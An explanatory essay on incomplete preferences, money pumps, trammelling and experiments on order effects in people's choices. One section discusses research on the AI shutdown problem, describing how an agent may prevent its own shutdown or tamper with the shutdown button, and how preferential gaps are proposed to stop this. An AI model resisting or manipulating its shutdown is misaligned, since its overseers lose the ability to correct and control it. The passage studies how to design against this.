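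The traveler could pass the test if a friend always joins her on trips from Washington and never on trips from Philadelphia. New York with a friend and New York alone are different enough to justify a preference between them. If the two trips differ only in where they start, New York is the same outcome in both, and her preferences are inconsistent.

In Broome's own example, Maurice's preferences seem to form a cycle because he would feel cowardly if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home. If it is rational to mind this, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a separate outcome, and there is no cycle. If it isn't rational, he has no grounds for treating the two ways of staying at home differently, and his preferences are cyclic. Transitivity remains a requirement in both cases, but applying it requires a judgment about which preferences are rational. Some philosophers,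 following David Hume, hold that reason can't criticize what a person wants, so they can't use Broome's test, and without it transitivity rules out almost nothing.

Whether the woman with the two jobs passes Broome's test depends on why she refuses A−. She might feel humiliated to return to the bank at lower pay after rejecting its better offer. In that case her history is part of what she would be getting, and we may count A− after refusing A as a separate outcome. But she can follow the backward-looking rule without caring about her past for its own sake, using it only to choose between two jobs she doesn't rank. She then wouldn't pay anything to get A− without having first refused A. By Broome's test, A− is then the same outcome whether or not she refused A, and the table with three rows describes her behavior correctly but not her preferences.

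This also affects whether she violates decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on what she can still reach. If "A− after refusing A" were a different outcome, she and a woman who had never been offered A would face different options, so they could choose differently without violating the principle. If it is the same outcome, redescribing her choices doesn't settle whether she violates it.

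### A committee whose members can veto

An agent whose preferences have gaps has no utility function, but a group of utility functions can describe it. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and pizza with both toppings to pizza with one. It won't trade a pizza with only pepperoni for one with only mushrooms, or the reverse.

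We could number the pizzas 0 for plain, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Whenever the agent has a preference, it prefers the higher number. But this would also be true if we swapped the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth objects that such a numbering treats the agent as having a hidden preference between those two, when it just keeps whichever one it has.

He replaces the agent with a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and ignores mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and ignores pepperoni.

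| Pizza | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any swap that lowers their own utility. Neither objects to swapping plain for pepperoni. The first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee's choice between pepperoni and mushroom therefore depends on which pizza it already has, although its members' utilities never change.

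Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The number of members it needs is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher in every ranking. Two members are enough for the pizzas. Two are also enough for the jobs, if one cares mainly about pay and the other mainly about art. An agent that wanted as many of ten toppings as possible, but never gave up one to get another, would need ten members.

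Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market as a whole generally doesn't, because its behavior depends on how wealth is spread among the traders. A series of price changes can shift wealth from some traders to others, so that the market as a whole holds a different portfolio even after prices return to their starting point. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. Wentworth suspects that people, too, behave like committees of competing wants. His argument doesn't cover choices under uncertainty.

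The committee describes status quo maintenance well. Under that rule, one keeps what one has unless offered something strictly better. The committee doesn't describe the woman who follows the backward-looking rule, because she may swap the bank job for the artist's job, which the member who cares about pay would veto. To describe her, we can keep the same two members, but we have to replace their vetoes with a rule that lets her choose freely when they disagree, and add a list of what she has turned down. Her preferences are then fixed, and her history changes only the list.

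### Filling the gaps in advance

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees, crediting an argument by Nate Soares. In *why not subagents* (2023), he and David Lorell use the example of sharing a pizza to argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to trades that fill them.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
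| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before trading starts, they could agree to both give up their vetoes.

Suppose that on half of all evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they give up their vetoes, they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom and still eat anchovy half the time, so John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

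The bargain is less attractive if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they have mushroom on only a quarter of evenings and anchovy on the rest, with the same offers as before. If both gave up their vetoes, David would now lose anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at signing gives David a one-in-three chance of losing his.

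| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his, David has a 1/3 chance of losing his | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

In the last row, both are better off than they were with their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, as with A, A+ and B. When no such pattern is left, any options the agent still doesn't rank behave like exact ties, and a utility function can describe the agent. They conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent with gaps can gain by committing to fill them.

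They acknowledge several weak points in the argument. The two diners ignore the future when they vote on a swap but consider it carefully when they sign the contract. This makes most sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the agent's preferences before it starts trading, or if evolution shapes them. If the diners expect different offers, they may not find a contract they both like, though they might be able to bet with each other. If they learn more about the offers while trading, they need to commit to a policy for responding to news rather than a fixed ranking.

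Thornley replied that the gain comes from the veto rule and not from the gaps. The Caprice Rule excludes any series of trades that ends worse than another available series. An agent that follows this rule already swaps A for B when it knows that A+ will follow, so a contract would add nothing.

The remaining case is an agent that can't see what will follow. Suppose it is equally likely to face either of Thornley's two pumps. One offers A+ only to those who take B, and the other offers B+ only to those who take A. The agent's chance of a loss is then one half, whatever it commits to. We can see why by listing where the agent ends up if it takes A with probability p and accepts A+ or B+ when offered.

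| Commitment | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always take A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always take B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Committing to B replaces A with A+ a quarter of the time, but it also replaces B+ with B a quarter of the time. The pizza contract had no such downside because nobody offered a better anchovy pizza to anyone who kept their mushroom pizza.

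A commitment reduces the agent's chance of losing if one pump is more likely than the other. Thornley points out that a lower chance of losing isn't always worth having, even for an agent with complete preferences. To adapt his example, suppose an agent that can't look ahead must choose between the bank job (A) and the same job at $500 a month less. Taking the pay cut has a 0.6 chance of leading to an offer of A with a $100 raise, and a 0.4 chance of leading to nothing. If the agent always takes A, it misses something better 60% of the time, compared with 40% if it always takes the cut. But missing the raise costs it an average of $60 a month (0.6 × $100), while being stuck with the cut costs an average of $200 (0.4 × $500). The agent should therefore commit to A, even though it will miss out more often.

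Wentworth and Lorell's argument works against a committee that has vetoes and a good idea of which offers are coming. It doesn't show that every agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by filling them. However, Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent never gains by *keeping* its gaps either, and Thornley concedes that this is a problem. An agent that prefers A to A− has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the agent might later choose A−. But if it has a gap between A and B and comes to prefer A, it will only make choices that its old preferences already allowed. The agent therefore has no obvious reason to defend its gaps, though they may last anyway.

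### Trammelling

An agent that never signs a contract might still fill the gaps in its preferences one choice at a time. In the table of what the woman takes after each refusal, she can at first choose either job from every pair. After refusing A, she must take B over A−, and after refusing A+, she must also take B over A. This shrinking of the options an agent may permissibly choose is called trammelling. If it went far enough, she would choose like someone with complete preferences.

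Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers this worry for agents that follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for combining memory with foresight. Part of the answer, written with Eric Chen, is that what an agent chose doesn't show what it was permitted to choose. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have gone the other way, so walking towards the hay doesn't mean it prefers hay.

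Petersen also shows why no complete ranking can replace one that has gaps. Suppose an agent might take either A+ or B from {A+, A, B}. A complete ranking can allow this only by making A+ and B exactly equal. Since B+ is better than B, it must then be better than A+, so the agent should always take B+ from {A+, B, B+}. But an agent with a gap between the two kinds of job might still take A+, so a complete ranking that fits the first set fails on the second.

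This is a good argument about what the agent would do across many sets of options, but a single series of choices is much weaker evidence. Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. He says complete preferences couldn't produce this, since the free swaps suggest a tie and B+ should then beat A. Another participant in the discussion replied that an agent that likes A best could make the same choices, since it might go through B on its way back to A. An observer would need to see what the agent does when it can't return to A.

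Whether trammelling occurs depends partly on what the agent foresees. If the woman knows from the start that an offer of A− will follow B, her plan already excludes A−. When she later refuses A−, she is carrying out that plan, and her options haven't shrunk since she made it.

Now suppose she has never considered that another offer might come, so she takes B over A thinking the choice is final. If she is then unexpectedly offered A, she may accept or refuse, so she is as free as before. Petersen proves that this holds generally when the surprise brings only new opportunities to get the same outcomes, at least if no chance events are involved. But if she is unexpectedly offered A−, she has to refuse it. This is real trammelling, because she had no preference between A− and B and no earlier plan that excluded A−.

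Petersen shows that there is a limit to how much the rule can narrow her choices. Suppose her options fall into classes, such as bank jobs and artist's jobs, where she can rank any two jobs in the same class but no two jobs in different classes. The best job in each class is never worse than anything she has passed up, so the rule never excludes it. However many choices she makes, she can still choose either the best bank job or the best artist's job.

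The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. If there are ten jobs in each class, a bank job can be paired with an artist's job in 100 ways. Suppose she has passed up the best job in both classes. In 18 of the pairs, only one job is the best in its class, and she has to take it. In another 81, both jobs are worse than something she has passed up, so she breaks the rule whichever she takes. The rule leaves her free to take either job only in the remaining pair, which contains the best of each class. Petersen would reply that an agent that does well will usually be choosing among the best options in each class, so the gaps between those options are the ones that matter.

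Most people's preferences also don't divide options as neatly as these classes do. Someone who can't choose between the bank and the studio would probably choose the bank if it paid an extra $20,000 a month. She can then rank the better-paid bank job above both the ordinary bank job and the artist's job, although she can't rank those two against each other. Her options therefore don't fall into separate classes, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

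### Why AI researchers want gaps that last

Petersen and Wentworth were arguing about these results because Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down depends on agents having lasting gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the difficulty, which Thornley proved as a theorem in 2024. Under assumptions that include transitive preferences and backward induction, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will choose to prevent its shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown comes at different times. A trajectory is a whole course of events, so the history is already part of the outcome. The latest version of the proposal, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, revised July 2026), calls this condition Preferences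 Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. To train such agents, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues 2024) uses a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. If agents tended to fill their gaps as they made choices, this training might not keep them willing to shut down.

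### Does the first choice already settle the rest?

Wentworth replied to Petersen that the distinction between what an agent may choose and what it does choose doesn't help with shutdown. As he understands Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. He thinks trammelling still happens, but all at once at the first choice. When somebody turns the agent on, it might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it, even though it could have picked another plan.

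Petersen answered that the agent doesn't mind exchanging options that are both permitted at the start. If A and B are both permitted, the agent is content with either, or with any lottery between them, so it has no reason to make one more likely. If only A were permitted, it would have a reason to shift probability towards A. Thornley's proposal requires an agent that sees nothing to gain from tampering with the button.

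But an agent with nothing to gain might still tamper. Suppose the woman has the artist's job, and her employer will move her to the bank unless she pays a dollar. She has no preference between the bank job and the artist's job minus a dollar, so she may pay. Petersen agrees that permissibility isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and also relies on Thornley's other requirements.

Neutrality+ shows what such a requirement adds. Suppose an agent will earn 3 coins if it shuts down after one hour and 10 coins if it shuts down after two, and the two are equally likely. For one coin, it can raise the chance of the longer run to 90%. An agent that maximizes expected coins pays, because its average rises from 6.5 coins to 8.3 (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9). An agent with Neutrality+ ignores the change in the probabilities. It doesn't pay, because paying would leave it with one coin fewer whether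 it shuts down after one hour or two.

Another participant in the discussion raised a harder case, which resembles the single-sweetening money pump. In that money pump, Dynamic Strong Maximality requires an agent to swap A for B because A+ will be offered next. Suppose the agent stays on in A and A+ but is off in B. It will then reliably switch itself off in order to come back on in a better position. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, so neither is mandatory. That is true of the final outcomes, but the participant objected to the first step, where the agent has no choice.

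Wentworth then restated his concern in terms of revealed preferences, meaning the preferences shown by an agent's choices. People would offer the agent chances to pay to have the button pressed, and chances to pay to have it left alone. It should refuse both, while still paying for better results when the button is pressed and when it isn't. No ordinary utility maximizer can do this across enough different offers, because some would be worth more to it than they cost. Wentworth therefore asked whether an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can keep a gap in its behavior, even when it is highly capable and its environment is rich in opportunities, and he called this his main crux.

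Petersen thought the limits on trammelling were grounds for optimism. But the exchange with Thornley ended without a definite answer, because Petersen hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's other principles.

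## Do people's choices change with the order of the questions?

The agents so far have followed rules that somebody wrote down. When an earlier question changes a real person's later answer, the experimenter has to work out why. The person may be following a memory rule, like the woman who won't take a bank job at lower pay after turning down the same job at better pay. Their tastes may have changed. Or they may never have had a settled preference, and may have made up an answer on the spot from whatever was in front of them.

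These explanations lead to different predictions. The memory rule affects her choice only when a new offer is worse than something she has refused. A change of taste should affect every later choice about the same goods. If she invents her answer, irrelevant details should easily change it, but only when the choice is hard.

### What a person is holding

The best-known experiment on possession used coffee mugs and chocolate. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave 76 students a mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to trade the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Students who wanted to trade held up a piece of colored paper, and an experimenter made the swap at once. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could trade it for a mug. A third group of 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

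| Started with | Chose the mug | Chose the chocolate | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% | 76 |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% | 87 |
| Neither | 56% | 44% | 55 |

If the students had complete preferences that didn't depend on what they held, these percentages should have been about the same in every row. Knetsch attributes the differences to people weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. On this view, a student's ranking of the mug and the chocolate changes when somebody hands her one of them.

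The same figures also fit preferences that never change if, as Mandler suggests, people keep what they have unless they strictly prefer something else. Since 11% gave up a mug for chocolate and 10% gave up chocolate for a mug, about 11% strictly prefer chocolate and about 10% strictly prefer the mug. The other 79% don't prefer either and keep whatever they were given. In the group that started with nothing, 56% chose the mug. If 10% did so because they preferred it, the remaining 46 percentage points came from the undecided students, so 58% of them must have picked the mug.

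This fit isn't evidence for Mandler, because three unknown shares could have been chosen to fit almost any three results. The 79% also seems high for the share of people who can't rank a mug against a bar of chocolate. The small-improvement test, which adds a little money to the trade, would have identified the exact ties, but it couldn't have distinguished a preferential gap from a dislike of losses.

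Knetsch also measured the effect in money. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars and asked for the lowest price they would accept for both. He gave 39 others two dollars and asked for the smallest number of bars they would take in return. A random draw set the actual terms, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. To check that the students understood this, he first had them price an imaginary ticket worth $2.50, for which the right answer in whole dollars was $3. He stopped the experiment in the four groups where more than a quarter got this wrong.

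The students who owned the chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, and the students who owned the cash valued it at $0.90. Among the chocolate owners, 95% wanted at least a dollar a bar, but only 33% of the students with cash valued a bar that highly. If the two groups had similar tastes, then at a price just under a dollar about 5% would sell, 33% would buy, and 62% would do neither. Students would behave this way if they had gaps in their preferences and kept what they had, or if they minded losses. Mandler objects to the explanation based on losses because letting preferences change with possessions makes many claims about them impossible to test. That is a reason to prefer theories with fixed preferences where they work, but it doesn't show why the students chose as they did.

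The main rival explanation is that the experimental procedure produces much of the effect. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued this in the 2000s, and the effect disappears in the laboratory under certain changes to the procedure. Knetsch's classroom could plausibly have discouraged trading. A student who is handed a mug may take it as a present, or as a hint that the mug is the better item. To trade it, she has to hold up a sign in front of the class. Someone who slightly prefers chocolate might keep the mug out of politeness.

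Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, found that the endowment effect persisted in markets where people had opportunities to learn. This makes inexperience a less likely explanation, but practice wouldn't remove a hint built into the way people receive their mugs.

The backward-looking rule can't explain the result. None of these students had turned anything down before the trade was offered, so they would have been free to swap under it. Their choices fit either a taste that changes with possession or fixed preferences with gaps. Politeness probably enlarged the difference between the groups.

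### What a person was asked first

A question can affect later answers even when it gives the person no new information. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described what they called "coherent arbitrariness". They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits named higher prices, although the digits had nothing to do with the products. But each student's prices were consistent with one another, so a student would still pay more for the better of two bottles of wine.

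Suppose a high number leads someone to value an ordinary bottle at $20 and a fine one at $30, while a low number would have led her to value them at $10 and $15. Either way she ranks the bottles correctly, and nobody can exploit her by trading one bottle for the other. But a trader who could make her forget the high number and start again with the low one could sell her the ordinary bottle for $20 and buy it back for $10.

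A rival explanation is that people are learning: they may reasonably treat the first price they see as information about quality, as a shop's price tag often is. This is much less plausible when a student knows that the price came from her own social security number. Her taste in wine presumably hasn't changed either. Most likely, she makes up the first price she gives, then remembers it and chooses later prices to fit. Her prices are then consistent with each other, even though the first was arbitrary.

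Asking people to describe themselves can also affect what they do next. Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023), in *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, ran three pre-registered online studies with 1,000 participants each. They measured willingness to take risks, patience and generosity, each in two ways. One was a rating from 0 to 10, in which participants said, for example, how willing they were to give up something today in order to benefit in the future. The other was a task about money:

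- For risk, participants made 31 choices between a lottery and a sure amount.
- For patience, they made 25 choices between 100 units of money today and between 100 and 185 units in a year.
- For generosity, they divided a sum between themselves and a charity.

A random half of the participants did the money task first, and the others rated themselves first. The first and third studies used imaginary money. In the second, one participant in twenty had one of their answers carried out for real.

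| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Money task first | Self-rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to charity, imaginary money | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Share given to charity, real money | 0.318 | 0.393 |
| Patience in the task, imaginary money | 0.416 | 0.478 |
| Patience in the task, real money | 0.418 | 0.440 |
| Self-rated generosity, first study | 0.544 | 0.705 |
| Self-rated patience, first study | 0.615 | 0.695 |

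(The rows with imaginary money come from the first study. The shares given to charity aren't comparable between the first and second studies, because the sum to be divided also changed.)

With real money, people who had just rated their own generosity gave an average of £3.93 out of £10, 24% more than the £3.18 average among people who hadn't. Choices in the risk task didn't shift reliably in any of the studies.

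Kopsacheilis and Goerg suggest that people like to think of themselves as patient and generous. Someone who has just called herself generous may try to live up to it, and someone who has just kept most of the money may think less of herself. They also conclude that real payment prevents the order effect in the patience task, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when people were paid. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with about 500 people in each group, a drop as large as the one they found, from 0.062 to 0.022, would occur by chance about one time in seven even if payment made no difference.

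Order also affected how well the two measures agreed. In the first study, the correlation between self-rated patience and patience in the task was 0.485 when the task came first and 0.268 when the rating came first. The rating question is vague, so one person may think of her savings and another of her diet. After 25 choices about money, both will think of money. When Kopsacheilis and Goerg rewrote the question to ask explicitly about finances, the correlations were 0.409 and 0.382, too close to tell apart. So at least part of this order effect comes from how people interpret the question, and their preferences could be the same throughout.

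The higher donations are consistent with people making up their answers on the spot, influenced by what they have just said about themselves. This explanation requires them to remember what they said, but it doesn't depend on any option they turned down. Each participant saw only one order, so we know how the average answers changed but not which participants would have answered differently in the other order. The paired questions also came one right after the other, and Kopsacheilis and Goerg expect weaker effects when a survey places them further apart.

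Questions can also affect answers further down a questionnaire. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* reports order effects from attitude questions asked before people said what they would pay for climate policies, in an online survey about climate change. Earlier research had mostly looked at the order of the valuation questions.

### How many questions came before

A long series of similar questions can change how people answer even if no single question has much influence. Suppose every question offers $20 today or a larger sum later. At first a careful person might work out the rate of return. After a while she may notice that the $20 never changes and start dividing the later sum by the number of days instead. This shortcut is quick and gives consistent answers, but she is unlikely to use it when deciding whether to pay off a credit card.

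Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, looked for such shortcuts. In their first experiment, 300 people made 32 choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. The amounts and delays were hidden in boxes on a screen, and participants opened a box by moving the mouse over it. On average, they opened boxes 8.9 times for the first question and 4.9 times for the last. They also shifted some of their effort from weighing each offer as a whole to comparing the two offers on a single feature.

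Which feature participants compared depended on whether the screen showed delays in days or hours. People who saw hours increasingly compared the delays, and they chose the larger, later payment less often. How people feel about waiting can't explain this, because 48 hours is the same wait as two days. Boredom doesn't seem to explain it either. Each choice came up twice with slightly altered amounts, and people's answers to the later questions were no less consistent than their answers to the earlier ones.

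Li and colleagues then asked whether such shortcuts make the measured preferences less useful. They took existing data on 1,308 people who had answered 20 questions about sooner and later payments. After each question, they estimated how fast a payment loses value for each person as the wait grows, and how much extra value it loses merely by not being immediate. They checked how well each estimate predicted the person's answers to 12 other such questions. The first estimate predicted best after nine questions and the second after seven.

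That is the source of the paper's headline claim that accuracy can peak after as few as seven questions. But the peak was in predicting answers to one set of questions from answers to another. For everyday behavior, such as smoking and flossing, predictions from the first estimate stopped improving after about six questions and didn't reliably get worse. For the credit scores of 417 people in another dataset, accuracy levelled off at about seven. So the later questions didn't improve predictions of real behavior, but there is no firm evidence that they made them worse.

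The clearest decline came from a small eye-tracking experiment in which 70 people made 20 choices, each among four laptops. Li and colleagues used these choices to predict a separate choice among six laptops. When the separate choice came last, the average probability they assigned to the laptop each person chose peaked at 69% after six questions, then fell as they added more. It peaked at 56%, after only three questions, when the separate choice came first. Over the 20 questions, the share of on-screen information that participants looked at fell from 77% to 61%.

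Each of these peaks has a simpler explanation. In the payment data, a computer chose the questions based on each person's earlier answers, so the two options became closer in value and the later questions were harder. In the laptop experiment, everyone saw the same questions in the same order. If a few questions after the sixth happened to be unusual, predictions would get worse wherever those questions appeared. The mouse-tracking experiment avoided this problem by shuffling its questions, but it didn't test predictions.

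There is good evidence that people change how they answer as they go through a questionnaire, but weaker evidence that this distorts the measurement of their preferences. They learn a way of getting through the questions, which an investigator may mistake for a preference. This would happen whichever payments they had turned down, so it doesn't come from remembering the options they refused.

### The same question again

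The simplest test of whether answers depend on the past is to repeat a question exactly. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between two lotteries at a time. Each lottery paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. Some choices were easy, such as between a lottery that paid 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens and one that paid 5, 5, 5 or 31. Others were hard, such as between 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and 19, 32, 38 or 86, which both pay 43.75 on average.

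In the first part, each of ten questions came up four times without warning, with other questions in between. Three of the four were identical, and the other also let students pay one token to have the computer choose between the lotteries by coin toss. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, which the students knew in advance. A computer picked one round from the two parts for payment, so nobody could collect on both lotteries by choosing each once.

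Across the three identical versions in the first part, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did. Almost all the changes were on hard questions. With repeats in a row, 33% to 48% of students varied their answers to each hard question, compared with at most 6% for each easy one.

A shifting mood is a poor explanation for changed answers to three identical questions in a row, though it could explain changes across a long session. Agranov and Ortoleva found that 23% of students changed their answers only when the repeats were far apart, which could fit changing tastes or mistakes. But 61% changed their answers to easy or hard questions both when the repeats were far apart and when they came in a row, and never did so when one lottery was plainly better. Agranov and Ortoleva also considered whether students were still discovering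 what they liked. If so, answers should have settled as the session went on, but most students were still changing theirs in the later part.

Exact ties don't explain the wavering well either. The hard questions weren't always those in which the two lotteries were closest in value, and closeness in value was a poor predictor of who would waver. Overall, 29% of students paid the token for the coin toss at least once, which someone who was exactly indifferent would not have done. Someone with a preferential gap might pay, but would have no particular reason to.

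Of the students who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79% wrote afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often mentioning hedging or diversification. But varying answers has no benefit under expected utility. Only one round pays, so choosing one lottery twice and the other once amounts to a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second. The value of that mixture is a weighted average of the two lotteries' values, so it can't be higher than the value of the better one.

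Preferring a mixture of two lotteries to either one alone makes sense for someone who judges each option by the least favorable of several utility functions, which is roughly the model that Agranov and Ortoleva use. Suppose one lottery scores 10 by her first function and 2 by her second, and the other scores 2 and 10. Each lottery's worst score is 2, but an even mixture scores 6 by both functions, so she prefers the mixture. Like Wentworth's committee, she has more than one utility function, but she definitely prefers mixing, whereas the committee has a gap in its preferences.

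People also vary their answers when the stakes are larger or the choice isn't a gamble. In short follow-up experiments that each repeated a single question three times, about half of the participants varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34% for a choice between payments at different times and 42% for a choice about dividing money among people. Agranov and Ortoleva's later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), connects the wish to randomize with both incomplete preferences and departures from expected utility. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* is less favorable to both ideas. In an experiment designed to separate the explanations for mixing choices, random variation accounted for most of the mixing. Incomplete preferences and a taste for mixtures each had some support but accounted for little of it.

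A student's varied answers show history dependence only if her earlier choices affect her later ones. This is true of a student who deliberately spreads her answers, because she has to remember what she chose last time, but not of one who tosses a mental coin each time. We can't tell these students apart from the percentages alone. Three tosses of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time, so a student who tosses one varies her answers three quarters of the time. If 48% of students vary on a question, they could all be deliberate spreaders, or 64% of all students could be tossing coins (0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48) while the rest have a firm answer.

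The students' written explanations suggest that they spread their choices deliberately, though people may invent reasons afterwards for something they did on a whim. Either way, the backward-looking rule permits the spreading, as long as the student has a preferential gap between the two lotteries.

### Losing money to one's own answers

Some inconsistencies do cost people money, and it matters whether people stop being inconsistent once they have lost some. The usual example is preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Suppose a woman would rather have a 90% chance of $4 than a 30% chance of $14. But she would buy or sell the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, perhaps because being asked for a price makes her focus on the size of the prize.

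A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buy the safer bet from her for $3.50. She ends up with no bet, as at the start, and is $1.50 poorer.

In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people's preference reversals in this way, and the reversals subsided. People may have stable underlying preferences that they discover when mistakes cost them money. Or they may learn a rule, such as never pricing a bet higher than another bet they would rather have.

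The second reading assumes less. The woman can stop the losses by lowering her price for the long shot, raising her price for the safer bet, or choosing the long shot. Any one of these would make her consistent, whether or not it reflects what she really wants. In the social security number experiment, people gave consistent prices from an arbitrary starting point, so consistency is poor evidence that someone has discovered a preference. And if practice were enough to discover one, Agranov and Ortoleva's students should have settled on their answers to the hard questions. They didn't, because nobody was taking their money and so they had no losses to correct.

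This may also help explain why owners kept overvaluing their mugs in markets that gave them opportunities to learn. An owner who refuses a fair price still has her mug, so she may never notice that she missed anything. The gap between her buying and selling prices even protects her from the trader. If the woman with the two bets would sell the long shot for $5 but pay only $3 to get it, he can't start the money pump by selling it to her for $5.

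An experimenter could test whether exploited people had discovered a preference by stopping the trading and offering them unfamiliar bets. People who had only learned to keep one pair of prices consistent might reverse their preferences again on the new bets. Learning a general rule about prices would prevent those reversals, but people's prices might still depend on an irrelevant number they saw first. If they had really discovered a preference, that number should not affect their prices.

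## How should rational choice be tested when history matters?

An experimenter can study choices between the bank job (A, or A− at lower pay and A+ at higher pay) and the artist's job (B) by asking isolated questions or by making a series of offers. Comparing four agents shows what each method reveals. One has a complete ranking with B at the top. The other three have a preferential gap between B and every bank job, and they toss a coin when their rule permits more than one option.

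| Agent | Takes B from {A−, B}, holding nothing | Swaps B for A−, never having been offered A | Swaps B for A−, after turning down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, B first | Always | Never | Never |
| Gaps, no memory | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Gaps, backward-looking rule | Half the time | Half the time | Never |
| Gaps, status quo maintenance | Half the time | Never | Never |

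All three agents with gaps look the same when they are asked isolated questions, as the first column shows. If the experimenter gives each agent B before making an offer, the agent that keeps its status quo behaves differently from the other two. Only a sequence in which the agent first turns down A can distinguish an agent that follows the backward-looking rule from one that has no memory.

Isolated answers can also make an agent look exploitable when it isn't. An agent with gaps in its preferences that chooses separately from {A, B} and {A−, B} will take B over A and A− over B a quarter of the time, as if its preferences formed a cycle. But if it follows the backward-looking rule, nobody can get it to trade A for B and then B for A−.

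An agent can also escape a money pump without having complete preferences. In the last column, three of the four agents always refuse A−, but only one of them has a complete ranking. Even the agent with no memory refuses it half the time.

### Fresh subjects or the same person twice

If each subject answers only one question, no earlier question can have influenced her, but the experimenter sees only group totals. If half of the subjects take job B over job A, they may all be tossing coins, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Asking the same person again can distinguish these cases, but the first question may influence her second answer.

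*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tests whether people's choices obey decision-tree separability, meaning that they depend only on what people can still reach. Each of 377 people had one paid task. One group chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Two other groups got the same choice only if they first survived a risk, which they had a one in four chance of doing. The second group picked one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with nothing. The third group picked six of eight squares one after another, and only one of the eight was a losing square.

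Machina's defense of people who don't maximize expected utility gives a reason to expect a difference. Many people, like his gambler, prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but choose the gamble when the chances of both shrink in proportion. Economists call this the common ratio effect. By Machina's reasoning, people who show this effect and have just survived a risk should count that risk as part of the gamble, and so choose the 80% chance of £14 more often. If people instead don't like to push their luck, survivors should choose it less often.

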